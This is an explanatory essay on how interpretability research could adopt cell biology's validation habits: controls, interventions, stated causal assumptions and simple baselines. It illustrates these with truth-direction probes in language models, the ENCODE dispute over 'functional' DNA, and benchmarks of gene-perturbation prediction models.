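# What AI interpretability can learn from how biologists validate computational claims about cells

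## Cells, neural networks and the claims made about them

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and what they compute. Researchers mostly study large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers write the procedure that trains such a model, but training sets the billions of numbers inside it, and nobody assigns any of them a role. Researchers therefore have to use measurements, and usually a lot of further computation, to infer how the model arrives at an answer.

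Like interpretability researchers, cell biologists study complex systems without a blueprint. Thousands of genes are active in a living cell, their products interact, and the instruments return large tables of noisy counts. Biologists use these tables to make claims about what the parts of a cell do. To find out which claims are wrong, they routinely run controls, deliberately interfere with one part, and repeat the work with a second instrument or in a second laboratory. Interpretability researchers make similar claims about neural networks but check them less consistently.

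### What biologists measure

Nearly all cells in a body carry the same genes but differ in which of them are active. A cell copies an active gene into molecules of RNA and uses many of these to build proteins, which carry out most of the cell's functions. Single-cell RNA sequencing produces a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. Each entry is the number of RNA molecules from that gene that the procedure detected in that cell. Such a table can have tens of thousands of columns, and public databases now hold data from more than 100 million cells, according to Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*.

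A biologist can learn very little from the raw table. Sequencing misses many of the molecules, so a zero can mean that a gene is silent or that it is active but was not detected. Total counts also vary between cells for technical reasons, and samples from different laboratories or machines have further differences. A standard analysis therefore divides each cell's counts by a factor based on its total, takes logarithms, and compresses the thousands of columns into about 50. The last step usually uses principal component analysis, which approximates the centred table X by a product, X ≈ ZW. W holds the patterns of gene activity that vary most across the cells, and Z records how strongly each cell shows each pattern. Software then links every cell to its nearest neighbours in Z and sorts the cells into clusters.

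The number 50 is a rule of thumb. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mention a method with a better theoretical basis that finds between 10 and 300 patterns above the noise, depending on the data. So the analyst's choices affect the result before anyone makes a claim about biology.

Sequencing single cells requires taking the tissue apart, which destroys the record of which cells were next to each other. Spatial transcriptomics measures gene activity while recording where in the tissue it occurs. One family of methods uses microscopy to detect fluorescent tags bound to chosen RNA molecules in a slice of tissue. This gives single-cell detail or better, but *From pixels to cell types* explains that it works for only a limited number of genes at once. The other family sequences the RNA and covers all genes, but it collects the RNA in spots that can each cover 1 to 50 cells, according to *Decrypting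 cancer's spatial code*.

Researchers then have to work out the mix of cell types in each spot. Most existing data come from a platform whose spots are 55 micrometres wide, and *Decoding cardiac homeostasis and injury* describes the usual method, deconvolution. A program takes the typical profile of each known cell type from single-cell data and estimates the mixture that best accounts for the spot. If the tissue contains a cell type that is missing from the single-cell data, the program attributes that type's RNA to the types that are included.

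### What they claim, and how they interfere

The simplest claim drawn from such data is that a cluster of cells belongs to a particular type. For example, if a cluster shows high counts for genes that biologists associate with T cells, a kind of immune cell, the analyst labels it as T cells.

The claim that one gene regulates another is more ambitious. When the activity of two genes rises and falls together across thousands of cells, an algorithm draws an arrow from one to the other, and many such arrows make a gene-regulatory network. Some programs also use other evidence, such as CellOracle, one of the tools that Monfort-Lanzas, Rungger and colleagues (2025) review in *Machine learning to dissect perturbations in complex cellular systems*. It includes a measurement of which stretches of DNA are open, since a regulating protein can bind more easily there.

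A program infers that one cell signals to its neighbour if the first has RNA for a signalling molecule, the second has RNA for the corresponding receptor, and the program finds the pair in a database. Monfort-Lanzas and colleagues warn that this can produce false positives because RNA is only a stand-in for protein.

Finally, a model may predict how cells will respond to a perturbation, a deliberate change to one part of a system made to learn what depends on that part. The program scGen compresses the profiles of treated and untreated cells, computes the difference between the two groups as a vector, and uses that vector to predict how cells that nobody has treated would respond.

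Biologists can also carry out the perturbation. In CRISPR, a short guide RNA leads a protein to a chosen gene. In the original form, the protein cuts the DNA there, which often disables the gene. CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) uses a version of the protein that cannot cut the DNA but binds to it and lowers the gene's activity. Perturb-seq combines these tools with single-cell sequencing. The experimenter adds guides for many genes to one pool of cells, then reads which guide each cell received and how active its genes are, so a single experiment measures the effects of disabling or suppressing each of many genes.

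### What interpretability researchers measure

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. A network's activations are the numbers it computes at an internal point for a given input. Software can record them exactly, so the difficulty is working out what they represent.

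Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds something to the list it receives. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose *Understanding AI from the Inside* surveys the field, the step at layer ℓ is roughly

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention + MLP.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. Each layer has many attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between token positions.

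*From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes a set-up in which a model receives a short statement and has to reply "Yes" if it is true and "No" if it is false. Suppose the statement is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and the model replies "No". What the model computed about the tower has to reach the position where it gives its answer, and only attention heads can carry it there. Somewhere along the way, the activations may come to represent the statement as false.

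Looking for such a mark in a single neuron, which is one number in the list, mostly fails because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions or units in the network's activations that are supposed to stand for something. If a feature is a direction, its strength on a given input is the length of the activation's projection onto it.

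One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. The researcher collects the activations for many statements, labels each statement true or false, and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with truth. That information may still have no effect on the model's answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

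A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labels, to approximate another network's activations, h, using a few active features out of many. The approximation is h ≈ Dz, where each column of D is a feature's direction and z lists the features' strengths. Training penalises the approximation error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most entries of z to zero. The researcher then looks at the texts on which a feature is strongest and names it.

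This is close to what biologists do with X ≈ ZW. They reduce tens of thousands of genes to a few dozen patterns, whereas an SAE usually has several times more features than the activation has numbers and lets only a few of them be active at a time. But in both fields the algorithm returns unlabeled patterns, and a person decides what they mean.

A circuit is a set of connected network parts that, according to the researcher, carries out one behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to strengthen features that promote the answer "Austin". The model also used a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

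Ablation and activation patching are the neural-network counterparts of laboratory perturbation tools. Ablation removes or blanks out part of a network to see what changes, much as CRISPRi turns down a gene. Ablating a direction means subtracting each activation's component along it. According to *From Directions to Cones*, if the direction encodes truth, ablating it while the model evaluates a true statement should flip the answer from "Yes" to "No".

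Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another. In the example, the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", saves the activation at one layer and one token, and inserts it at the same place during the run on "Rome". The rest of the computation goes on as normal. The effect is

s = M(original run) − M(patched run),

where M could be the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". A large change in either direction means that something at that place matters to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues made a swap of a similar kind when they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, after which the model answered "Sacramento".

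### Two claims with the same form

One example of a claim about cells is "transcription factor A switches on gene B in T cells". A transcription factor is a protein that binds to DNA and raises or lowers the activity of genes. Such a claim usually starts from the observation that T cells with more RNA from A also have more RNA from B. An example of a claim about neural networks is "feature F encodes that a statement is false, and the model uses F when it answers". This simplifies a line of work that *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) made prominent. The paper trained probes on true and false statements, then intervened along the directions those probes found.

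In each case, researchers find a pattern by computation and claim that it is a working part of the cell or network. The pattern is that two things vary together across cells or inputs, but the claim implies that changing the part would change what comes after it.

The claim that gene A regulates gene B can be false even when the correlation between them is real. A third factor may switch on both genes, or B's product may act on A rather than the reverse. The cluster labelled "T cells" may also contain two kinds of cell, one with both genes active and one with neither, in which case the correlation gives no evidence about regulation inside any one cell.

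F can also turn out to be something other than falsehood. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements, and from the fourth layer on they separated true from false almost perfectly. On negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 got the answers almost exactly backwards, so those directions were not tracking falsehood. Probes from the middle layers did carry over to negation. There may also be more than one candidate for F. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that directions that hold across many kinds of truth coexist with directions specific to a single domain.

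Even a direction that encodes falsehood may play little part in the model's answer. *The Geometry of Truth* compared two probes fitted by different methods to the same statements about cities, using LLaMA-2-13B, an openly available model from Meta. It then shifted the model's activations along each probe's direction to try to make the model treat false statements as true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats the false statements fully as true, one direction scored 0.77 and the other 0.13. The network claim at least distinguishes "encodes" from "uses", whereas the cell claim covers both with "switches on", so a reader can easily mistake evidence of correlation for evidence of causation.

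### Why compare the two fields

Interpretability researchers already compare their work to biology. Lindsey and colleagues put "biology" in their title, liken their tools to a microscope and suggest that features are to models what cells are to organisms. They call the analogy loose because features, unlike cells, are not yet well defined. They treat the circuits they trace as hypotheses to test by perturbation, and report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

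The similar order of work in the two fields is a better reason for interpretability to borrow methods from cell biology than a shared name. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. A biologist who uses gene-expression counts to form clusters and then proposes a link between two genes has done the first two steps but still has to test the link. Cell biology has much more experience with this kind of testing than interpretability does.

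Several interpretability papers call for firmer standards of evidence, including Lin and Liu's *Position* (2026), *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) and Lan, Oozeer and colleagues' *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026). The last of these cites a precedent from biology, the "Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment" (MIAME), which Alvis Brazma and colleagues published in 2001. Microarrays are an older technology that measures the activity of thousands of genes at once on a small slide. MIAME lists what a laboratory must report so that others can interpret the experiment, repeat it and compare it with their own, but a laboratory can report everything on the list and still be wrong about cause and effect.

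## Deciding what a claim says and what would refute it

The words in a claim about a cell or a network often have a weak reading and a strong one. "Encodes" can mean that a researcher can read a property off the activations, or that the rest of the network uses those activations to represent that property. An experiment may support the weak reading without testing the strong one, so anyone checking a claim first has to decide which reading is meant. Biologists have argued for years about one such word, "function".

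### The dispute over functional DNA

ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, is a large project to map the working parts of human DNA. The ENCODE Project Consortium (2012), in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, reported on 1,640 datasets and said in the summary that it could "assign biochemical functions for 80% of the genome". Little more than 1% of the genome codes for proteins, and many biologists had thought most of the rest was "junk" that does nothing for the organism.

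The 80% follows from the consortium's definition of a functional element as a segment of DNA that encodes a defined product or displays a reproducible biochemical signature. A stretch of DNA therefore counted if, in at least one cell type, the cell copied it into RNA, a protein bound to it, or its packaging had certain features. Stretches copied into RNA covered 62% of the genome, and regions whose packaging proteins carry particular chemical marks covered 56.1%. Sites where transcription factors and similar proteins bind covered only 8.1%. The consortium's strictest criterion, which required either a known binding pattern at a bound site or the footprint of a protein on the DNA, gave 8.5%. The same data therefore yield totals that differ by a factor of nine, depending on what counts as function.

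Graur, Zheng, Price and colleagues (2013), in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, objected that activity is not the same as function. Mutations occur in all DNA, but natural selection tends to remove damaging ones from useful sequences, so those sequences change little over evolutionary time. Less than 10% of the genome shows this kind of conservation. If 80% were functional, at least 70% of the genome would have to keep its function indefinitely without selection to protect it.

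This objection depends on a distinction between what a stretch of DNA does and why it exists. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* (2015) illustrates the distinction with a car accident in which a pedestrian dents the car's hood, an effect nobody would call the pedestrian's function.

The evolutionary test has a weakness too. Biologists judge whether a sequence is conserved by comparing its rate of change with that of DNA presumed useless, often the remains of transposons, sequences that copy themselves around the genome. Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, called this circular, because whether those remains are useless is part of the dispute. They also argued that regulatory DNA can change more freely than protein-coding DNA and still work. Methods that allow for fast-changing sequences give higher estimates, but *Mutational Load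 and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020) puts the range of evolutionary estimates at 3–15%, still far below 80%.

ENCODE scientists conceded the main point in a 2014 reply, *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*. Kellis, Wold and colleagues wrote that biochemical signatures "cannot be interpreted as definitive proof of function on their own". A signature may be a by-product of function or may occur by chance. For example, the transcription factor GATA1 is critical at some DNA sites that raise gene activity in developing red blood cells, but it also binds many other sites where researchers have found no sign of function.

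Kellis and colleagues added that the other kinds of evidence also have limits. Geneticists change a piece of DNA and look for a consequence. Many biologists regard this as the gold standard, but it can miss a sequence that has a backup elsewhere, and researchers have deleted large, highly conserved segments without any visible effect on the animal. Conservation can also miss working sequences, such as a regulatory site near the haemoglobin genes that is barely conserved across mammals. Kellis and colleagues therefore recommended combining all three kinds of evidence, and considered the maps far more important than any percentage.

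The project has since changed its wording. In *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020), an activity counts only if it has a mechanistic role in regulating genes or the genome. The project's catalogue now lists "candidate" regulatory elements, which cover about 8% of the genome. In *Perspectives on ENCODE* (2020), Abascal, Acosta and colleagues describe the work of finding out what these elements do as "still in its infancy". They also report tests of about 400 candidates in mouse embryos, in which candidates with stronger biochemical signatures were more likely to be active in the expected tissue. The signatures therefore help researchers choose what to test, but they do not prove that an element has a function. *Genomic indicators of gene function* (2026) also requires researchers to demonstrate function, with "junk" as the null hypothesis.

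### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe that predicts from a network's activations whether a statement is true gives the same sort of evidence as ENCODE's assays. Both show reproducibly that a signal is present, but not whether anything in the network or cell depends on it.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on neuroscience to make this distinction between information that an outside observer can decode from a system and information that the system's later stages use. Researchers can decode what category of object a person is looking at from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it. Their examples from neural networks include Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who found that language models can encode grammatical and other linguistic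 properties that their training task did not require.

Saying that a model "uses" feature F means that F affects the model's answers, regardless of why training produced F. The natural test is therefore to change F and see whether the answers change.

If the answers do change, F is causally relevant in the terms of Hu and colleagues, but its causal role is still unknown. F might carry the verdict "this statement is false" to the place where the model answers. It might only make the word "No" more likely. Or it might mark a sentence as unusual, and a later layer might treat unusual sentences as false. Ablating F could flip the answer from "No" to "Yes" in all three cases.

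When researchers briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, for example, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. Silencing the region also disturbs the circuits downstream of it, so the immediate breakdown is poor evidence that the region itself produces the song.

To identify a part's role, Hu and colleagues advise researchers to say what operation it performs and predict where and when the effect should appear, which other quantities should change, and which should stay the same. In the cell example, factor A might raise gene B directly, by binding to a site near it, or indirectly, by switching on a third gene that acts on B. CRISPRi against A would lower B either way. If the effect is direct, deleting the binding site should also lower B, and turning down A after that should change B little further. If the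 effect runs entirely through the third gene, deleting the site should not change B.

Hu and colleagues also advise treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis, since a researcher who looks for a single direction will tend to find one even if the network spreads the information over many. They recommend finding out how parts with known roles depend on each other. In mice, for example, activity in a brain area that prepares movements recovered quickly after researchers silenced it on one side of the brain, but did not recover in time when they silenced both sides. This suggests that each side can keep the plan going and restore it in the other. Hu and colleagues also want researchers to ask how far a result depends on the way they measured it, and which parts of an explanation stay the same when conditions change. They do not test whether studies that follow this advice about reasoning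 hold up better than studies that ignore it.

### Six levels of result

Researchers who apply interpretability methods to AI models trained on biological data have to separate claims about the model from claims about the cell. A scale from that field sorts results into six levels, and the table applies it to the two running examples. The scale is meant for findings about a model's internals, so the column on cells adapts it.

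| Level | Kind of result | "A switches on B in T cells" | "F encodes falsehood, and the model uses it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A researcher can decode a property | RNA from A and RNA from B rise and fall together | A probe separates true statements from false ones |
| 2 | The pattern has a coherent interpretation | A is a known transcription factor that can bind near B | F is strong on false statements of many kinds, including negated ones |
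| 3 | It adds information beyond simple baselines and known confounders | The link remains after correction for cell subtype and total RNA count | F sorts statements better than their wording alone does |
| 4 | Intervening on it has an effect | CRISPRi against A lowers B | Ablating F changes the model's answer |
| 5 | It carries over to new settings or becomes a standalone tool | The effect appears in other donors and laboratories | A matching feature has the same effect in other models |
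| 6 | It predicts an unknown fact that a later experiment confirms | B falls in patients who take a new drug that blocks A | The model accepts false statements on a topic where F is weak and nobody had tested it |

Testing the cell claim requires a result at level 4, because "switches on" is a causal phrase. For the network claim, results at levels 1 to 3 are relevant to "encodes", and results at level 4 are relevant to "uses".

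Research on truth directions has produced results at several of these levels. The early-layer probes that got negated statements backwards reached level 1 but failed at level 2. *The Geometry of Truth* compares two directions. The one with a large effect on the model's answers provides good evidence at level 4, and the other provides weak evidence.

A result can also meet the standard for a higher level without meeting those for the levels below it. For example, ablating a feature may change the answers even if the researcher has mislabeled it. Level 4 requires only an effect, so it establishes causal relevance but not the causal role.

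### Assumptions that papers leave out

An intervention supports a causal claim only if certain conditions hold, and the experiment may not check them. Economists call these conditions identification assumptions, and they expect a paper that makes a causal claim to state them. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to adopt the habit. They list three assumptions behind activation patching:

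- Circuit completeness: the parts under study account for all the causal routes to the behaviour.
- Pathway exclusivity: the patch does not activate a parallel route that is normally dormant, which is one way patching can produce an illusion.
- Metric sufficiency: the score reflects the property of interest. If F is supposed to carry a verdict about truth, for example, a higher score for "Yes" has to reflect a changed verdict and not just a preference for the word.

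Claims about the features of a sparse autoencoder rest on four more:

- Dictionary basis recoverability: the autoencoder finds the model's own features, and not one of many equally good ways to divide up the activations.
- Feature atomicity: the features do not break down into simpler ones.
- Monosemanticity: each feature stands for a single coherent concept.
- Feature completeness: the autoencoder captures every feature that matters causally.

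The assumption of basis recoverability already looks doubtful, because autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same model find partly different features.

To see how often papers state such assumptions, Lin and Liu first examined 10 well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and related methods. They chose the papers deliberately, and a single coder rated each one. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some. In the coder's judgment, none included a test that could have refuted the causal claim, and three partially checked how sensitive the conclusions were.

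The coder found what Lin and Liu call validation metric substitution in five of the papers. These papers report a good score on some measure, such as the size of an ablation effect, and treat it as support for a causal claim without saying what else must be true for the claim to hold. Another three did this in part. The two that distinguished the score from the assumptions were both critiques of existing methods.

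Two people then independently rated a larger set of 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract cannot show whether the full paper has such a section. Their result therefore adds little to the earlier finding of zero in 10, which itself comes from a small, hand-picked sample.

The two raters also disagreed considerably about how far papers disclosed their assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more about what kind of claim the abstract made, with a kappa of 0.56. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers counted as substituting a metric for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Lin and Liu see the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. It could equally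 mean that the rating rules were vague, or that abstracts contain too little to judge by.

The audit does show that some prominent papers made causal claims without stating what those claims depend on. Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. Authors would test each main assumption, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it. They would also discuss what happens to the paper's conclusions if the main assumptions are false.

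The ENCODE dispute suggests that stating a definition is not enough to prevent misunderstanding. The 2012 paper defined "functional element" in its introduction, but its summary used the word "functions", which many biologists understood to mean much more. Authors also need to choose words that claim no more than their definitions do.

### Whether engineers need any of this

Lin and Liu apply their proposal only to papers that use causal language. They reply to people who regard interpretability as engineering, where a method is good if it works and needs no theory of causes, that authors can describe their results without such language. They answer the objection that formal statements are premature by saying that they ask only for the assumptions an intervention already requires, not for a particular theory of causation. They admit that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate,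 and want reviewers to look for assumptions that a result could contradict.

Their reply to the engineers is right for some uses. If a team suppresses a feature and the model then makes fewer errors on a good test set, the team can report that result without knowing what the feature represents.

If the team instead wants to use F as a lie detector on questions it has not tested, it relies on F continuing to track falsehood when the topic, the wording or the model's instructions change, which is a claim about what F is. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* makes a similar point about debugging. To repair a model through one of its features, an engineer needs a stable part, predictable effects from changing it, and a clear criterion of success. The paper finds that many proposed features fall short because changing them alters several behaviours at once, the effect varies between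 similar inputs, or several different features seem to explain the same behaviour.

### Rewriting the claim about F

The claim "feature F encodes that a statement is false, and the model uses F when it answers" does not say which model it concerns, what kinds of statements it covers, or how large an effect would count as use. A version that experiments could refute might read:

> In LLaMA-2-13B, at a named layer and on the last token of a statement, F is stronger for false statements than for true ones. This also holds for negated statements and for topics that were not used to find F. Ablating F on false statements moves the model's answer towards the one that means "true", whether that answer is "Yes" or "No", and has little effect on its answers to unrelated questions.

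The part about "Yes" and "No" distinguishes two possible roles for F. The researcher shows the model a false statement, then asks either "Is this true?" or "Is this false?". Models of this type process text from left to right, so the activations on the statement are the same whichever question follows. If F carries the verdict, ablating it should move the answer to "Is this true?" towards "Yes" and the answer to "Is this false?" towards "No". If F merely promotes the word "No", ablating it should move both answers towards "Yes".

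The researcher also has to fix the thresholds before running the experiment. The exact numbers are a matter of judgment, but with the ones below, each of these results would count against the claim:

- F sorts fewer than 90% of the negated statements or new topics correctly. F then does not encode falsehood in general, though it may encode something narrower.
- Ablating F moves the answer less than halfway from "false" to "true" on average. F may still encode falsehood, but the model does not depend on it to the extent claimed.
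- Ablating F moves the answer towards "Yes" for both questions. F affects the choice of word, and the claim has its role wrong.
- Ablating F changes the answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions by a similar amount. F then does something more general than the claim says.

A researcher could explain away the second result, because the network may also represent falsehood in other places, and those may be enough when F is gone. Geneticists face the same difficulty with genes that have backups, and sometimes must disable two or three together to see an effect. The researcher should therefore decide beforehand whether a small effect refutes the claim. If it does not, the plan should name the other features to ablate along with F, and state how small the joint effect must be for the researcher to give up the claim.

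## Controls, null models and simple baselines

A threshold such as "F sorts 90% of the statements on new topics correctly" is hard to judge without a comparison. If a probe also scores 85% on a network with random weights, most of the 90% doesn't come from what the network learned. Before biologists believe a computational result, they ask what result the method gives when there is nothing to find, and how well a trivial method does on the same task. They also ask whether a confounder, some other difference between the groups they compare, could have produced the result.

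### Controls in the laboratory

To test whether gene A switches on gene B, an experimenter adds CRISPRi guides against A to T cells and measures B. The procedure itself could change B, because the cells also take up foreign genetic material and make the CRISPR protein. Some cells in the pool are therefore given non-targeting guides, whose sequences match nothing in the genome. These cells go through every step except the loss of A, so the experimenter compares B between the two groups.

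Makers of microscopy-based spatial assays similarly include negative-control probes for sequences that do not occur in the tissue, so any signal from these probes is background. If the probe for gene B lights up no more often than the control probes, the map of B shows only noise.

Controls also depend on correct labels. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, found that a popular version of one Perturb-seq dataset listed some perturbed cells as controls. They released a corrected version, but models trained on it scored about the same as models trained on the original.

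### Predicting the effect of two perturbations

Simple baselines have cast doubt on single-cell foundation models, which developers train on gene activity from millions of cells in the hope that the models learn how genes depend on each other. The developers of two such models, scGPT and scFoundation, reported that their models could predict how gene activity changes after a genetic perturbation. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested this claim against simple linear baselines in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

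Ahlmann-Eltze and his co-authors took their main data from an experiment that used CRISPR activation to raise the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in K562 cells, a line of leukaemia cells. They trained each model on all 100 single perturbations and 62 of the pairs, then had it predict the other 62. They did this five times with different random splits.

The benchmark covered seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models: scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. The other two were GEARS, which draws on a database of gene functions, and CPA. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed for this task, so the benchmark included a linear step to convert their output into gene activity.

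The deep models competed with two baselines. The "no change" baseline predicts that perturbed cells look exactly like control cells. The "additive" baseline adds up the effects of the two single perturbations. For each gene it predicts

ŷ(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control),

where y is the gene's average activity on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a gene has a value of 2.0 in control cells, 3.0 when A is raised and 2.5 when B is raised. The prediction for both together is 3.0 + 2.5 − 2.0 = 3.5. Subtracting the control value prevents the starting level from counting twice. The formula has nothing to train and uses no data on pairs.

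All seven deep models made substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. The error was the distance between predicted and observed activity over the 1,000 most active genes. Other error measures and gene sets gave the same overall result.

Adding up effects works well partly because most genes respond additively. Of the 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, only 5,035, or about 4%, departed clearly from the sum. These departures, called genetic interactions, are what a biologist would most want a model to find. The additive baseline cannot find any because it always predicts the sum, but none of the deep models found them better than the "no change" baseline.

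"No change" finds some interactions because most real ones are buffering, meaning that the joint effect falls short of the sum of the single effects. Its prediction differs most from that sum where the single effects are large, as in the example above, where it predicts 2.0 instead of 3.5. The deep models also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted that two perturbations would reinforce each other, and correct predictions of this kind were even rarer. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary with the perturbation.

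Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used three CRISPRi datasets to test predictions for single genes that were absent from the training data. No deep model consistently beat either a simple linear model or a baseline that always predicted the average of the training perturbations. The most accurate method was a linear model that also used perturbation data from another dataset. Pretraining on perturbations therefore helped, but pretraining on large collections of unperturbed cells gave only a small benefit over random numbers.

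Some of the deep models' earlier successes seem to have come from comparison with weak baselines. The linear model in scGPT's original evaluation, for example, appears to have predicted no change for every unseen perturbation. Ahlmann-Eltze and his co-authors asked the deep models' developers to review the benchmark's code, but their study covers only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

Wong and colleagues used a different control to isolate what pretraining contributes, which a comparison with another method cannot do. They trained scGPT on perturbation data twice, once from its pretrained weights and once from random weights. The average difference in score was 0.004 on a correlation scale, well within what chance would produce.

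### A response that all perturbations share

The average of the training perturbations is a strong baseline partly because perturbed cells often differ from controls in the same way, whichever gene the experimenter targets. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, examined this shared response in ten datasets. In one of them, 46% of the perturbed cells were in G1, an early phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of controls. The researchers attribute the difference to perturbations that damage chromosomes, since cells of this line tend to stop dividing after such damage.

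A common score is the correlation between predicted and observed changes, with control cells as the reference. The observed change after perturbation p can be written as

Δ(p) = s + d(p),

where s is the shared response and d(p) is specific to p. If s is large, a model that predicts s every time gets a high score without distinguishing one perturbation from another. Across the ten datasets, the strength of the shared response had a correlation of 0.91 with scGPT's score and 0.95 with that of GEARS. In the dataset with the G1 difference, scores fell significantly when Viñas Torné and colleagues removed perturbed cells until the mix of phases roughly matched the controls.

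To fix this, they measure changes from the average of the perturbed cells, which largely removes s. All the methods then did poorly on unseen single-gene perturbations, with scGPT slightly ahead. But scGPT had learned something specific, because it could partly identify which unseen perturbations would make chromosomes unstable. It scored 0.73 on that test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The same problem affects the claim that A switches on B. If B is less active in cells that have stopped dividing, CRISPRi against any of the many genes that cells need to divide will lower B's activity, and a comparison with non-targeting guides will make each of those genes look like a regulator of B. So the experimenter should also compare cells that received guides against A with cells that received guides against other genes. Comparing only cells in the same phase of the cell cycle also helps,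 but it would hide any effect A has on B through the cycle.

### The dispute over scores

Other researchers attribute the poor results of deep models to the metrics used to score them. A typical perturbation changes tens to hundreds of genes out of thousands, so predicting average expression is right for nearly all genes but, as *Needles in the Haystack* points out, wrong for the few that matter.

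*The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) gives an extreme example from K562 cells. The correlation between GEARS's predictions and the observed activity of 5,000 genes was 0.977. For changes from control, the correlation was 0.076, lower than the 0.267 achieved by predicting the average change every time.

Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, propose using controls to test the scores themselves. The negative control is an uninformative prediction, such as the average, and the positive control is a prediction about as good as the data allow. Palla, in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, describes one such positive control, a sample of real cells that received the perturbation. If the two controls do almost equally well on a score, that score cannot show whether a model is any good.

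Miller and colleagues compared 13 scores on 14 datasets and found that mean squared error and the correlation of changes from control often failed this test. Scores that give more weight to the genes that changed did better, as did scores that rank predictions by how well they match the right perturbation. The Virtual Cell Challenge, a public contest, uses a version of the ranking score. On the better scores, deep models beat the average, "no change" and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive baseline too.

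The new scores also have weaknesses. *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, 2025) notes that a score restricted to the most changed genes has no negative examples, so it does not penalise a model for predicting changes in genes that stayed the same. Palla objects that the weights, like the reference point in *Systema*, depend on the dataset and how the researcher splits it, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

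Cole, Huizing and colleagues at the company GenBio AI tested more than 600 models in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (2026). On the dataset of gene pairs that Ahlmann-Eltze and his co-authors had used, they too saw little benefit from foundation models. On larger datasets, some models clearly beat the baselines. In K562 cells, the best closed 77% of the gap between the average and the limit set by experimental error. The most useful inputs came from existing knowledge, such as databases of interacting proteins, rather than from models trained on gene activity. The predictor simply averaged the effects of the most similar genes in the training data.

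The dispute was still open in late 2026. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, September 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 scores. One deep model, PerturbNet, was best at identifying the genes that changed, but no method consistently generalized to new cell types. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that complex models did not consistently beat linear ones on broad trends, and that the ranking changed with the score. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (November 2026) again found that predictors built on foundation models performed about as well as simple ones. Some deep models do beat the average, but these benchmarks did not find one that leads across tasks and scores.

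### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the data with methods common at the time. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. A scan measures many spots, and about one in 20 will pass the usual significance test by chance. Analysts therefore have to correct for the number of tests, which many researchers did not do then.

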